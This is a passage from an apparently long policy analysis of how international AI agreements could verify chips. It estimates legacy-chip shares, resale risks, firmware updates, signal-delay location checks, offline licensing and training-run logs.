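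Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry thinks this makes older chips obsolete long before companies finish depreciating them (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

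Amazon has cut its assumed service life from six years to five because AI technology is changing faster, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet have stayed at six, according to 李 in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, a Chinese financial news article from June 2026.

Burry's critics make different points. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the assumed lives are unreasonable. He sees more of a problem in US accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate an asset's components separately. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports a similar argument from the research firm Alpine Macro, which says that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to depreciating chips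 by the same amount every year, since a chip earns most of its money early.

For verification, planners need to know whether owners still find their chips worth running, and rental prices are better evidence of that than depreciation schedules. Much of the accounting dispute therefore doesn't matter here. If Burry is right, some companies will have to report lower profits, but owners don't unplug working chips just because their book value has reached zero. Duprey notes that Burry's own argument leaves room for older GPUs to keep commercial value. Rajgopal adds that the accounting isn't proved right just because old chips still work.

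### What old chips earn

For two years, falling rental prices seemed to support the pessimists. Zeoli's figures show that renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and about $3.60 by early 2025. The hourly price on one-year contracts, which are cheaper, reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. Most people in the market expected Blackwell to push prices down further.

Instead, rental prices rose. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 contracts were at $2.35 by March 2026, almost 40% above the low. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to inference (running trained models for users), especially for AI agents that work through long, multi-step tasks. A memory shortage also pushed rental prices up. Contract prices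 for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their level of a year before, and server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which made existing chips more valuable.

The market was still tight in the second half of 2026. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing, gives a median on-demand rent of $3.38 for an H100 in August 2026. It also cites a forecast that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that August that the company's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". She had an interest in describing demand as strong, but in the same month CoreWeave, a cloud company, signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

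All this evidence comes from a shortage that will eventually end. Duprey warns that Nvidia's Rubin chips could ease it and weaken demand for older models. Burry is also right that rents fall over the long run as chips age. Amazon launched the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and Zeoli finds it renting for $1.02 to $1.58 six years later, a decline of about 18% a year.

But what ends a chip's economic life is rent falling below running cost, and that is still some way off. Zeoli puts the cost of keeping an A100 running at about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for space in a data centre, with only $0.05 for electricity. If rent is *R*, running cost is *C* and rent falls by a fraction *d* each year, the two meet after

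*t* = ln(*R*/*C*) / −ln(1 − *d*)

years. For the A100, with *d* at 18%, that is another five to seven years, by which time the design would be 11 to 13 years old. An H100 at $2.35 an hour with the same running cost would pay its way until about 2035. If a glut made rents fall twice as fast, it would still last until about 2030. These dates are rough, since they ignore staff and repairs and assume a smooth decline, but they are far beyond the "one to three years" that Tom's Hardware once reported from an unnamed Google architect.

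The length of time cloud companies have kept earlier chips fits the longer estimates. Zeoli lists Google retiring its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch by his count, and Microsoft retiring the V100 at eight years. Both companies kept the older K80 for about seven years. He says none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working.

A limited electricity supply can lead a data centre to retire chips that are still profitable. Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that a data centre with a fixed supply should use it to run the most efficient chips it can get. He cites a claim that a B100, a Blackwell chip, draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. On those figures, a data centre that can power 10,000 A100s could instead run 5,000 B100s and do the work of 25,000 A100s. Its owner might well remove A100s that still work perfectly, which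 would then be for sale to anyone with spare electricity.

### Second uses and second owners

Most chips no longer used for frontier training probably stay where they are and do other work. Alpine Macro argues that a larger number of old chips can often replace new ones for inference, and says that Google runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. But SemiAnalysis finds that inference for some large models works best on the newest systems, while older H100s can offer the best value for training.

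Chips that move from training to other uses still belong in an agreement's inventory. A hundred thousand H100s that run AI models for customers this year could go back to training next year. They will also be able to do at least as much in 2030 as in 2024, and more if software keeps improving. Frontier AI will have advanced by then, but it would be just as easy to use these chips to exceed a limit set as a fixed amount of computing.

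Resale is harder to deal with, because it can scatter a cluster among owners unknown to inspectors. Hashrate Index, an industry blog, describes the A100 as one of the most actively traded used data-centre GPUs, with refurbished units listed from roughly $7,800 in early 2026. Private deals can be much cheaper. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites a Reddit thread in which a user puts 40-gigabyte A100s at $2,000 to $4,000 on eBay. It relied on asking prices from forums because it couldn't retrieve eBay's records of completed sales. An inspector trying to trace resold chips would face the same lack of records.

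Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s at one declared site sells them in lots of 250, about the size of the orders that Chinese grey-market dealers describe. The chips would then have 400 owners, each of whom may fall below any reporting threshold. Some of the chips would probably end up in China, where Alpine Macro expects the black market to keep filling gaps in supply. A small buyer may also keep a chip running longer than a cloud company would. A university department with an empty room pays for little beyond electricity, so it can keep running a chip long after the income from renting it out would have stopped covering the cost of space in a commercial data centre.

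Large clusters don't often break up like this at present. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) observes in *The Second Contract* that owners rarely move an installed rack, and that usually only the right to use it changes hands when a contract ends. Loan agreements also bar the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Even if a borrower defaults, the chips may stay together. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI under which the lenders could take over its Colossus cluster, then about 200,000 GPUs, and rent it to other AI companies until they recovered their money.

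Lenders could therefore help an inspecting party, as they have their own reasons to know where the chips are. But Zeoli says that borrowers typically repay these loans over three to five years. The restrictions on selling will tend to lapse around the time a design leaves frontier training, when its owner starts to want the space and power for newer chips. For Blackwell, this will start in about 2028. Inspectors would do best to complete their inventory before then, while most of the chips are still with their first owners.

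## How fast new chips would outnumber the old

Few AI chips break for good, and owners often have reason to run old ones for a decade. So legacy chips will become a small part of the world's AI computing capacity only if manufacturers add a great deal of new capacity. The cut-over date is the day from which every new AI chip is compliant. The legacy share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that legacy chips supply. It is practically 100% on the cut-over date, and it falls faster the faster capacity grows.

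### When compliant chips could be ready

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could develop the necessary hardware security in 18 months to four years. It expected making chips tamper-evident or tamper-proof to be the hard part, and thought moderate effort would probably close the other gaps. Ansari, citing the CNAS report, adds another four years for the features to become widespread enough, which makes a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

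*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article in a forecasting newsletter, draws a longer estimate from the same report. It assumes that full tamper-proofing takes 4 to 8 years to develop and subtracts about a year for progress since 2024. It then adds 3 to 5 years for replacing the chips at major data centres, for a total of 6 to 12 years from early 2026.

Other estimates are shorter, mostly because they concern hardware added to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think one version of a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the device as pairing the AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor", which makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. *Verification for International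 AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible "within a few years" given serious effort. One scheme it describes would install special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres.

| Estimate | What it covers | Time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Developing hardened features for new chips | 1.5 to 4 years | Leading chip firms do the work |
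| CNAS, as cited by Ansari | The same, plus wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years | Deployment follows development |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof chips, plus replacement at major data centres | 6 to 12 years | Ample funding and cooperative chip firms |
| Scher and Thiergart | Designing and testing one retrofit device | Under 2 years | Excludes installation |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Verifying AI rules in data centres | "A few years" | Serious effort, including added hardware |

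These figures conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different kinds of hardware and use different standards for when deployment is finished. A retrofit doesn't require a new chip design, and a tamper-evident chip is easier to make than one that can withstand years in a foreign government's laboratory without inspection. The newsletter article estimates how long manufacturers would need to produce as much new capacity as already exists. If the stock grows 1.65-fold a year, the estimate is 1.4 years, which the article raises to 3 to 5 years to allow for slower production, delivery and installation. Legacy chips would still provide half the total capacity at that point.

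The work that the development estimates describe has also barely begun. If Nvidia had started serious work when CNAS published its report, an 18-month development period would have ended in July 2025. According to the article, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but none was active when the article was written. The article gives about a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, falling to perhaps 15% if governments don't push for it. It describes these figures as intuitive guesses, but government demand plausibly matters more than engineering here.

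Verification features need not take up much of a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip, built from standard circuit components. Ansari describes a version in which each block tracks an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The delay comes from designing the blocks, attacking them to find weaknesses, and fitting them into a manufacturer's schedule. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, Nvidia introduces a new data-centre design about every one to two years, so a feature that isn't ready when engineers settle one design probably has to wait for the next.

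### How fast capacity is growing

Quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means they double every nine months. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The two rates are already close, as the stock's estimated rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 42 million by the end of September 2026 is equivalent to about 2.7-fold growth a year.

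Other published growth rates differ mainly because they cover other periods or manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes the rush after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in a year. For Nvidia alone, it estimates 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

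It is much less clear that 2.5-fold annual growth can continue for another four years. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing each year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Four more years of 70% growth would take it above $8 trillion a year. Epoch AI sees no guarantee of rapid growth after 2026, and thinks the present trend could continue only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

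Next year is easier to forecast, because many of the buildings are already under construction. In *Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis report, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect the world to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. They dispute the investor Brad Gerstner's guess of about 25 gigawatts, which looks low because, by their count, just 40 campuses have more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction for delivery that year.

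According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI gained 1.3 gigawatts and about 1.3 million H100-equivalents during 2025, which gives a rough conversion rate of 1 million per gigawatt. If the stock reaches about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and AI chips fill all the new capacity, adding 25 gigawatts in 2027 would raise the stock about 1.5-fold, and adding 50 gigawatts would raise it about 1.9-fold. Newer chips do more work per watt, so growth could well be higher. A planner should still calculate with a growth factor of 1.5 as well as 2.5.

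### Calculating the legacy share

Suppose that the world has capacity *K* on the cut-over date, that capacity then grows by a factor *r* each year, and that nobody retires any chips. After *t* years the total is *K* × *r*ᵗ, of which legacy chips still supply *K*. The legacy share is therefore

*K* / (*K* × *r*ᵗ) = *r*⁻ᵗ

At 2.5-fold growth, it falls to 1/2.5, or 40%, after one year and to 16% after two.

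If annual sales stop growing at cut-over, the stock grows in a straight line. A stock that has been growing smoothly by a factor *r* a year is adding ln(*r*) times its own size per year at any given moment. For *r* = 2.5, that is 0.916*K* on the cut-over date. If sales continue at exactly that rate, the total after *t* years is *K*(1 + 0.916*t*), and the legacy share is

1 / (1 + 0.916*t*)

Sales of computing power could also keep growing slowly if spending stays flat while chips improve. With 30% more computing per dollar each year, the result falls between those of the other cases.

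| After cut-over | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Capacity grows 1.5-fold a year | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| Spending stays flat, chips improve 30% a year | 49% | 29% | 19% | 13% |
| Sales stay flat | 52% | 35% | 27% | 21% |
| Production stops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Leaving out retirements makes little difference. If 3% of chips fail permanently each year, the four-year figure with flat sales drops from 21% to about 20%.

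In every case where production continues, legacy chips supply less than half of the world's capacity within two years. Their share falls to 10% after about 2.5 years if sales grow 2.5-fold annually, 5.7 years if they grow 1.5-fold, and almost ten years if they stay flat. The four years that Ansari cites for wide deployment would be more than enough if the boom continues, but would leave about a fifth of capacity on legacy chips if annual growth slows to 1.5-fold.

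The most ambitious agreements might halt chip production at cut-over, as in the last row of the table. No compliant chips would then be added, so all remaining capacity would be legacy, though breakage would slowly reduce it. The parties would have to verify compliance almost entirely by other means, such as inspections and retrofits. A cap on production would have a milder version of the same effect. If annual sales fell to half their level at cut-over, the legacy share would still be 35% after four years.

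### Past generations and other measures

Nvidia's earlier chips provide a check on the model. By Epoch AI's estimates, chips older than the Hopper generation fell from 97% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in the first quarter of 2023 to 23% in the last quarter of 2024. Total capacity grew about fourfold over those 21 months, so the model with no retirements predicts a share of about 24%.

Ampere's share dropped from 86% to 21% even though nearly all of the older chips stayed in use. Their estimated capacity fell only from 8.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and even that small decline partly reflects Epoch AI's assumption that chips last five years on average. Epoch AI also inferred the mix of generations from known clusters that make up only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales. The estimates therefore support the general pattern but are not precise enough to support a difference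 of one percentage point.

Legacy chips' share of the world's computing power also depends on how that power is measured. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares raw computing speed with the capacity to run AI agents for users, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Raw speed grew 2.6-fold in a year and agent capacity 4.6-fold. If every chip added in such a year were compliant, legacy chips would end the year with 38% of the world's raw speed but only 22% of its agent capacity. An agreement that limits training should probably use raw speed, because agent capacity would understate how much training legacy chips can do.

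Legacy chips make up a larger share of all chips than of computing capacity, because new chips are faster. Google's suppliers delivered about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the third-quarter chips supplied twice as much computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. If the average compliant chip is three times as fast as the average legacy chip, then when legacy chips supply 16% of capacity, they will still make up about 36% of all chips (16 out of 16 + 84/3). The workload of inspectors who visit data centres to check serial numbers will therefore shrink more slowly than the legacy share of capacity.

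### The number of legacy chips stays the same

Legacy chips don't disappear as their share of total capacity falls. If the cut-over came at the end of September 2026, legacy capacity would be about 42 million H100-equivalents. After four years of 2.5-fold annual growth, total capacity would be about 1.6 billion H100-equivalents, and the legacy share would be 2.6%. Apart from the few chips that had broken, all 42 million H100-equivalents of legacy capacity would still exist, enough for 420 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

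Dilution helps when the danger depends on how much computing a state has relative to its rivals. If a state wants to overtake rivals that have far more compliant capacity under monitoring, a fixed number of old chips becomes less useful to it every year. Dilution does not reduce a danger that depends on an absolute amount of computing, such as training a model above a fixed limit. Planners should therefore report the amount of uncovered capacity in H100-equivalents next to every percentage.

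### The cost of delay

The legacy share follows the same curve after cut-over, whenever cut-over happens. A delay therefore doesn't change those percentages, but it can greatly increase the number of legacy chips. If capacity grows by a factor *r* a year, waiting *d* years multiplies the legacy stock by *r*ᵈ. For *r* = 2.5, waiting 18 months, the short end of CNAS's range, would multiply it by about 4, and waiting four years, the long end, by about 39.

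| Growth until cut-over | Cut-over at the end of September 2026 | 18 months later | 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 42 million | 166 million | 1.6 billion |
| Capacity grows 1.5-fold a year | 42 million | 77 million | 213 million |
| Sales stay flat | 42 million | 100 million | 196 million |

*Legacy capacity in H100-equivalents.*

The figure of 1.6 billion requires the $8 trillion of annual spending mentioned above, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast. But even with flat sales, a four-year delay leaves almost five times as much legacy capacity to deal with. At the recent growth rate, a single month adds about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, five times Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A planner who could either find all the smuggled chips or bring the cut-over forward by a month should, on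 numbers alone, choose the month. (Smuggled chips are more likely to be in the hands of somebody who intends to hide them, which is an argument the other way.)

This is a good reason to start with weaker features and improve them later. CNAS recommends a staged approach that begins with firmware and moves through tamper evidence to full tamper-proofing. Suppose manufacturers could add tamper-evident features after 18 months but would need four years for tamper-proof ones. If they wait for tamper-proofing, every chip in service after four years will be a legacy chip. If they start with tamper evidence, about 90% of capacity at that point will be at least tamper-evident if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 64% if it grows 1.5-fold. Inspectors would have to visit those chips from time to time to check for signs of tampering.

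Manufacturers could also start adding verification features before any agreement exists. CNAS points out that the features don't have to be used as soon as they are in the chips. If every new chip had carried them for two years before an agreement took effect, the legacy share would start at 16% with 2.5-fold annual growth, or 44% with 1.5-fold. Governments might find this easier to arrange than a treaty, since they could require the features for other reasons, such as enforcing export controls. However, China may not accept evidence from a mechanism designed for American export controls as neutral.

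A more drastic option is to stop production until compliant designs are ready. This would hold the legacy stock at 42 million H100-equivalents instead of letting it reach 166 million during an 18-month wait. Once factories returned to their previous output, the legacy share would follow the flat-sales row, falling to about half after a year. But it would mean 18 months without new AI chips, which seems politically conceivable only if governments were already alarmed enough to consider a halt for its own sake.

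### Countries and manufacturers that adopt late

In the model, every manufacturer switches on the same day. Some will probably be late, and the effect depends on how much they make. Google's TPUs accounted for roughly 2 million of the 9 million H100-equivalents added in the third quarter of 2026, or 22%. If Google adopted the features a year after everyone else, the world's legacy share two years after cut-over would be 21% instead of 16%, assuming 2.5-fold growth. If Nvidia, with about two-thirds of new capacity, were late instead, the share would be 32%. An agreement could therefore give a small manufacturer extra time, but giving Nvidia an extra year would double the legacy share.

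How fast new chips outnumber the old also depends on the rules for existing designs and orders. Manufacturers keep selling one generation after the next comes out, and several million H100-equivalents are usually between the factory and a working data centre. If the requirement applies only to new designs, Nvidia could keep making non-compliant chips for years. Buyers who dislike the features would also have a reason to stock up before the deadline, so a long notice period could increase the number of chips without them. A rule based on each chip's date of manufacture, with serial numbers as evidence, would be hardest to evade.

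A global figure obscures differences between countries. Most of the computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States, and only about a tenth to China. As an example of the imbalance, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point to a data centre that Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. It is one of China's largest, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

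Suppose China begins with 10% of the world's capacity and grows 1.5-fold a year, while everyone else grows 2.5-fold, and all new chips are compliant. After two years, the legacy share is 44% in China, 16% elsewhere and 17% worldwide. If none of China's new chips are compliant, the share of capacity that can't be verified through built-in features is 100% in China, but worldwide it rises only from 17% to 19%. The United States would care far more about the figure for China than the worldwide one, so an agreement should set targets for each party separately.

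CNAS observes that a handful of allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, and says the United States should seek cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Together these countries could probably get verification features into nearly all leading chips without asking China, but not into Huawei's Ascend chips. China would have to agree to that, and would presumably want some say over the features in American chips in return.

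### Factories outside the scheme

A factory that never adopts the features does more lasting damage than one that adopts them late. If a fraction *q* of new capacity is always non-compliant, the unverified share after *t* years is

*r*⁻ᵗ + *q*(1 − *r*⁻ᵗ)

If 5% of new capacity is unverified (*q* = 5%) and total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the unverified share will be about 7% after four years, instead of the 2.6% it would be if all new capacity were verified, and it will never fall below 5%. The amount of unverified capacity will keep growing as total capacity grows.

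A leak of even 1 per cent of new chips can matter. At the rate of September 2026, manufacturers were adding about 38 million H100-equivalents a year, so a leak of that size would be 380,000 a year, or nearly four clusters of 100,000 H100s. Public sales estimates have error margins many times larger, so inspectors would have to monitor the factories themselves. Both approaches to locating chips that Scher and Thiergart discuss require a secure supply chain. For the approach that uses features built into the chips, this includes checking that new chips contain the right mechanisms and resist tampering.

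Such checks are difficult even at a factory that admits inspectors. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey the ways someone could alter a chip between design and production. They find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommend several layers of defence. Random sampling, which works for missing chips, is only a partial answer here. If a manufacturer weakened the security block in every chip of a production run, any chip an inspector took from that run would be defective, but the defect would be hard to recognise among tens of billions of transistors.

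Verification features can be enforced only while chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari warns that this concentration may last only about as long as it would take to develop and deploy them. If production spreads to countries that stay outside the agreement, *q* will rise. If a tenth of new capacity came from such countries, the unverified share would never fall below 10%, however long the parties waited.

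## Updating the firmware of chips already in use

A firmware update can make legacy chips easier to verify, whereas adding compliant chips only reduces the legacy chips' share of the total. The manufacturer can write one update for all chips of the same model, and nobody has to open a server to install it. But the update can use only the hardware features a chip already has, and it has no effect until the owner installs it.

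Hopper and Blackwell chips can prove to an outsider which firmware they are running. At the end of September 2026, they supplied at least 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 25 million of the estimated 42 million H100-equivalents. On present evidence, firmware updates could cover little more than that share. Most of the remaining capacity comes from Google's TPUs and from Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips, and there is less public evidence about their security.

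### How an update reaches a chip

Four things have to happen:

1. The manufacturer writes the new firmware and signs it with a private key.
2. The owner installs it and restarts the server.
3. The chip checks the signature, and from then on refuses any older version.
4. The chip attests to the version it is running, and the inspecting party compares this with the approved one.

Only the manufacturer can sign a chip's firmware, so an inspecting party or chip owner that wants a new feature on an H100 has to persuade Nvidia to write it.

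Installing new firmware interrupts little work. If a restart takes each chip out of use for an hour, the owner of 100,000 H100s loses about $235,000 in rent at the contract price of March 2026, and can update a few racks at a time. Owners worry more about faults, because a bad update can disable a chip. A company with 12,500 servers will want to test new firmware on a few of them before updating the rest.

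Rollback protection makes a chip refuse older versions of its firmware. Checking the firmware's signature isn't enough, because older firmware also has a valid one. Without rollback protection, an owner could install the new version before an inspection and go back to the old one afterwards. Manufacturers typically prevent this by having the update burn a fuse in the chip or advance a protected counter, after which the chip rejects any lower version number. In a 2024 paper, James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 probably has this protection.

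Nobody can restore a burned fuse, so an owner who finds a fault in the new version cannot go back to the old one. A sensible rollout would allow both versions for a month or two before blocking the old one. Attestation would show inspectors which chips were still on the old version.

The process breaks down at different points for different chips.

| Chips | What goes wrong | What the inspecting party can do |
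|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | It lacks the revocation check that Nvidia added with Ampere, so an older signed version may still load | Assume the owner can reverse the update |
| Nvidia A100 | It can refuse revoked firmware but cannot prove to a distant inspector what it is running | Check the version during visits |
| H100 or Blackwell on an isolated network | Its signed answers cannot reach the inspecting party directly | Carry them out on a storage device, which rules out timing them |
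| H100 or Blackwell with a reluctant owner | The owner delays the installation or refuses it | Press the owner through the manufacturer, or count the chip as uncovered |
| Google TPUs | The company that signs the firmware also owns the chips | Ask for an independent review of the firmware |
| Huawei Ascend | Public evidence of rollback protection and attestation is lacking | Ask for a laboratory demonstration |

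Reluctant owners are the biggest problem, because an H100 keeps working well with old firmware. Nvidia could put some pressure on them by making new drivers require the update, refusing warranty repairs without it, or requiring cloud companies to update their H100s before buying its next generation of chips. These measures would have little effect on someone who bought smuggled chips and expects no help from Nvidia.

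If owners updated 95% of the 25 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.25 million would be almost twice Epoch AI's central estimate for the total number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Some of those chips would belong to careless owners and some to owners with something to hide, and a missing attestation looks the same in both cases.

### Location checks by signal delay

A location check times a chip's reply to a challenge. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a trusted "landmark" server in Singapore sends that chip a challenge and gets the signed reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip is then at most

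300,000 km/s × 0.004 s / 2 = 600 km

from Singapore. China's island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer. The reply therefore rules out Hainan and everywhere to the north of it.

The true distance is probably below 400 kilometres, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. Inspectors should still use the full speed of light in their calculations, because an evader could build a radio link faster than fibre.

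Any time the chip spends preparing its answer makes it look farther away. Each millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the upper bound on its distance, so a chip that took 50 milliseconds to produce a signature would add 7,500 kilometres, making the check nearly useless. New firmware could avoid this delay by sending back a secret number prepared in advance and signing a record of the exchange afterwards.

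Writing such firmware doesn't seem to be a large job. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate with landmarks. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told the publication he didn't think it would be "that much work" for Nvidia. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, says working prototypes already run on H100s.

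Network congestion can also slow a reply, so inspectors would send many challenges and keep the fastest answer. If only one challenge in ten avoids congestion, the chance that congestion slows all 50 challenges is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An owner can expand the chip's possible location to most of the globe by delaying every answer, but AI Frontiers points out that this would look suspicious.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a timing error of about a fifth of a millisecond. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen or a declared site from an undeclared one across town.

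The estimate comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, which assessed location checks in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the CSET researchers, reports that these were the only two methods of those CSET examined that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did.

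But CSET finds significant shortcomings in delay checks that it thinks have received too little attention. In its view, the checks help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. An agreement between rivals needs more than that, because American investigators couldn't follow up a lead inside China.

A chip can respond to a delay check only when it is switched on and connected, so the checks provide no new information about chips being shipped or stored. At the end of 2025, as much as 40% of the world's stock had not yet come into use, so those chips would not have responded even if no one was breaking the agreement.

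Delay checks are also much more useful to the United States than to China. American officials could use them to confirm that chips sold to Malaysia had stayed there. Chinese officials would learn very little from checks on chips in Virginia, because they already know where those chips are and would want to know what they are being used for.

### Licences that expire

If an owner ignores a location check, the chip keeps working. Petrie's 2024 paper describes firmware that disables a chip unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file that somebody could carry in on a memory stick, so the chip never has to be online, and researchers call the idea offline licensing. In outline, it could work like this:

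1. The chip produces a request that contains its identity and a fresh random number.
2. The regulator looks the chip up in its records and returns a signed licence with the same number and an allowance, say 90 days of operation.
3. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice or on another chip.
4. The chip counts down the allowance in protected memory, and stops or slows down when it reaches zero.

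Owners can reset an ordinary clock, so the allowance would probably count the chip's own clock cycles or operations instead of days.

Petrie thinks existing chips could support licensing within a year if they check the signature on their firmware, have rollback protection, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. He judges that the H100 has all three features. If each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips needed a new licence every 90 days, the regulator would have to issue about 2.6 licences a second, which a computer could easily do.

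A chip diverted at a random moment would have 45 days left on its licence on average. This is a large improvement on today, when a diverted chip keeps working for as long as the hardware lasts.

If the regulator stopped issuing licences during a political crisis, half of the chips would stop within about 45 days and all of them within 90. Few governments would willingly let a rival do that to their data centres. The parties could deposit a reserve of licences with a neutral body, or with the owner, but a one-year reserve would also let a cheating party compute unsupervised for a year.

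O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat licensing as an option governments might choose later, if the risks warrant it or the other side is less trustworthy. Bill Foster, the US representative who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, wants to act sooner. He plans to introduce a bill next year requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report of 12 November 2026.

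Licensing still depends on the owner installing the update that introduces it. Older firmware doesn't require a licence, so a chip that never gets the update keeps working without one. Once the update is installed, rollback protection prevents the owner from going back to the older firmware, and the chip stops working if the owner doesn't renew the licence.

This makes licensing a reasonable first step in the staged rollout CNAS recommends. Petrie points out that licensing through firmware and licensing through hardware would need the same laws and approval process. A regulator that started with H100s in 2027 would already have its records and procedures in place when better chips arrived.

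Nvidia tried something similar in early 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, so Nvidia released the RTX 3060, which roughly halved its speed when it detected Ethereum mining. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed it. Independent programmers recovered part of the lost speed that summer, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

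Nvidia's mining limiter lasted about 14 months, and the people who defeated it didn't need to open the cards. A licence should be easier to protect, because it only has to count, while the limiter had to detect mining from a card's behaviour. But the licence would also be used on chips that cost $25,000 or more each, and some of the people attacking it would work for governments. When Nvidia extended the limiter to more of its range in May 2021, it limited only newly made cards and left those already sold at full speed.

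### Logs of training runs

Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying training runs would also use firmware to help show what a chip has computed, which location checks and licences don't reveal. From time to time, the chip would take a snapshot of the model weights in its memory (the numbers that training adjusts) and log a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors could check that its weights produce the logged hashes.

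Logs of this kind take up little space. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so a chip that logged one every hour would fill about 280 kilobytes a year. Computing the hashes would not slow the chip much either. If the firmware could process 10 gigabytes a second, an H100 would need 8 seconds to hash its entire 80-gigabyte memory, or about 0.2% of each hour.

Doing this on chips already in service is harder. Their firmware would have to find the weights in memory while somebody else's program was running, and each chip in a large cluster holds only a slice of the model. The owner may also try to delete parts of the log. An H100 could number and sign each entry and store the log on the server's ordinary disks, because a missing number would reveal a deletion. But the chip would then have to retain the last number it used even after a power cut, which requires the same secure memory that a licence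 needs.

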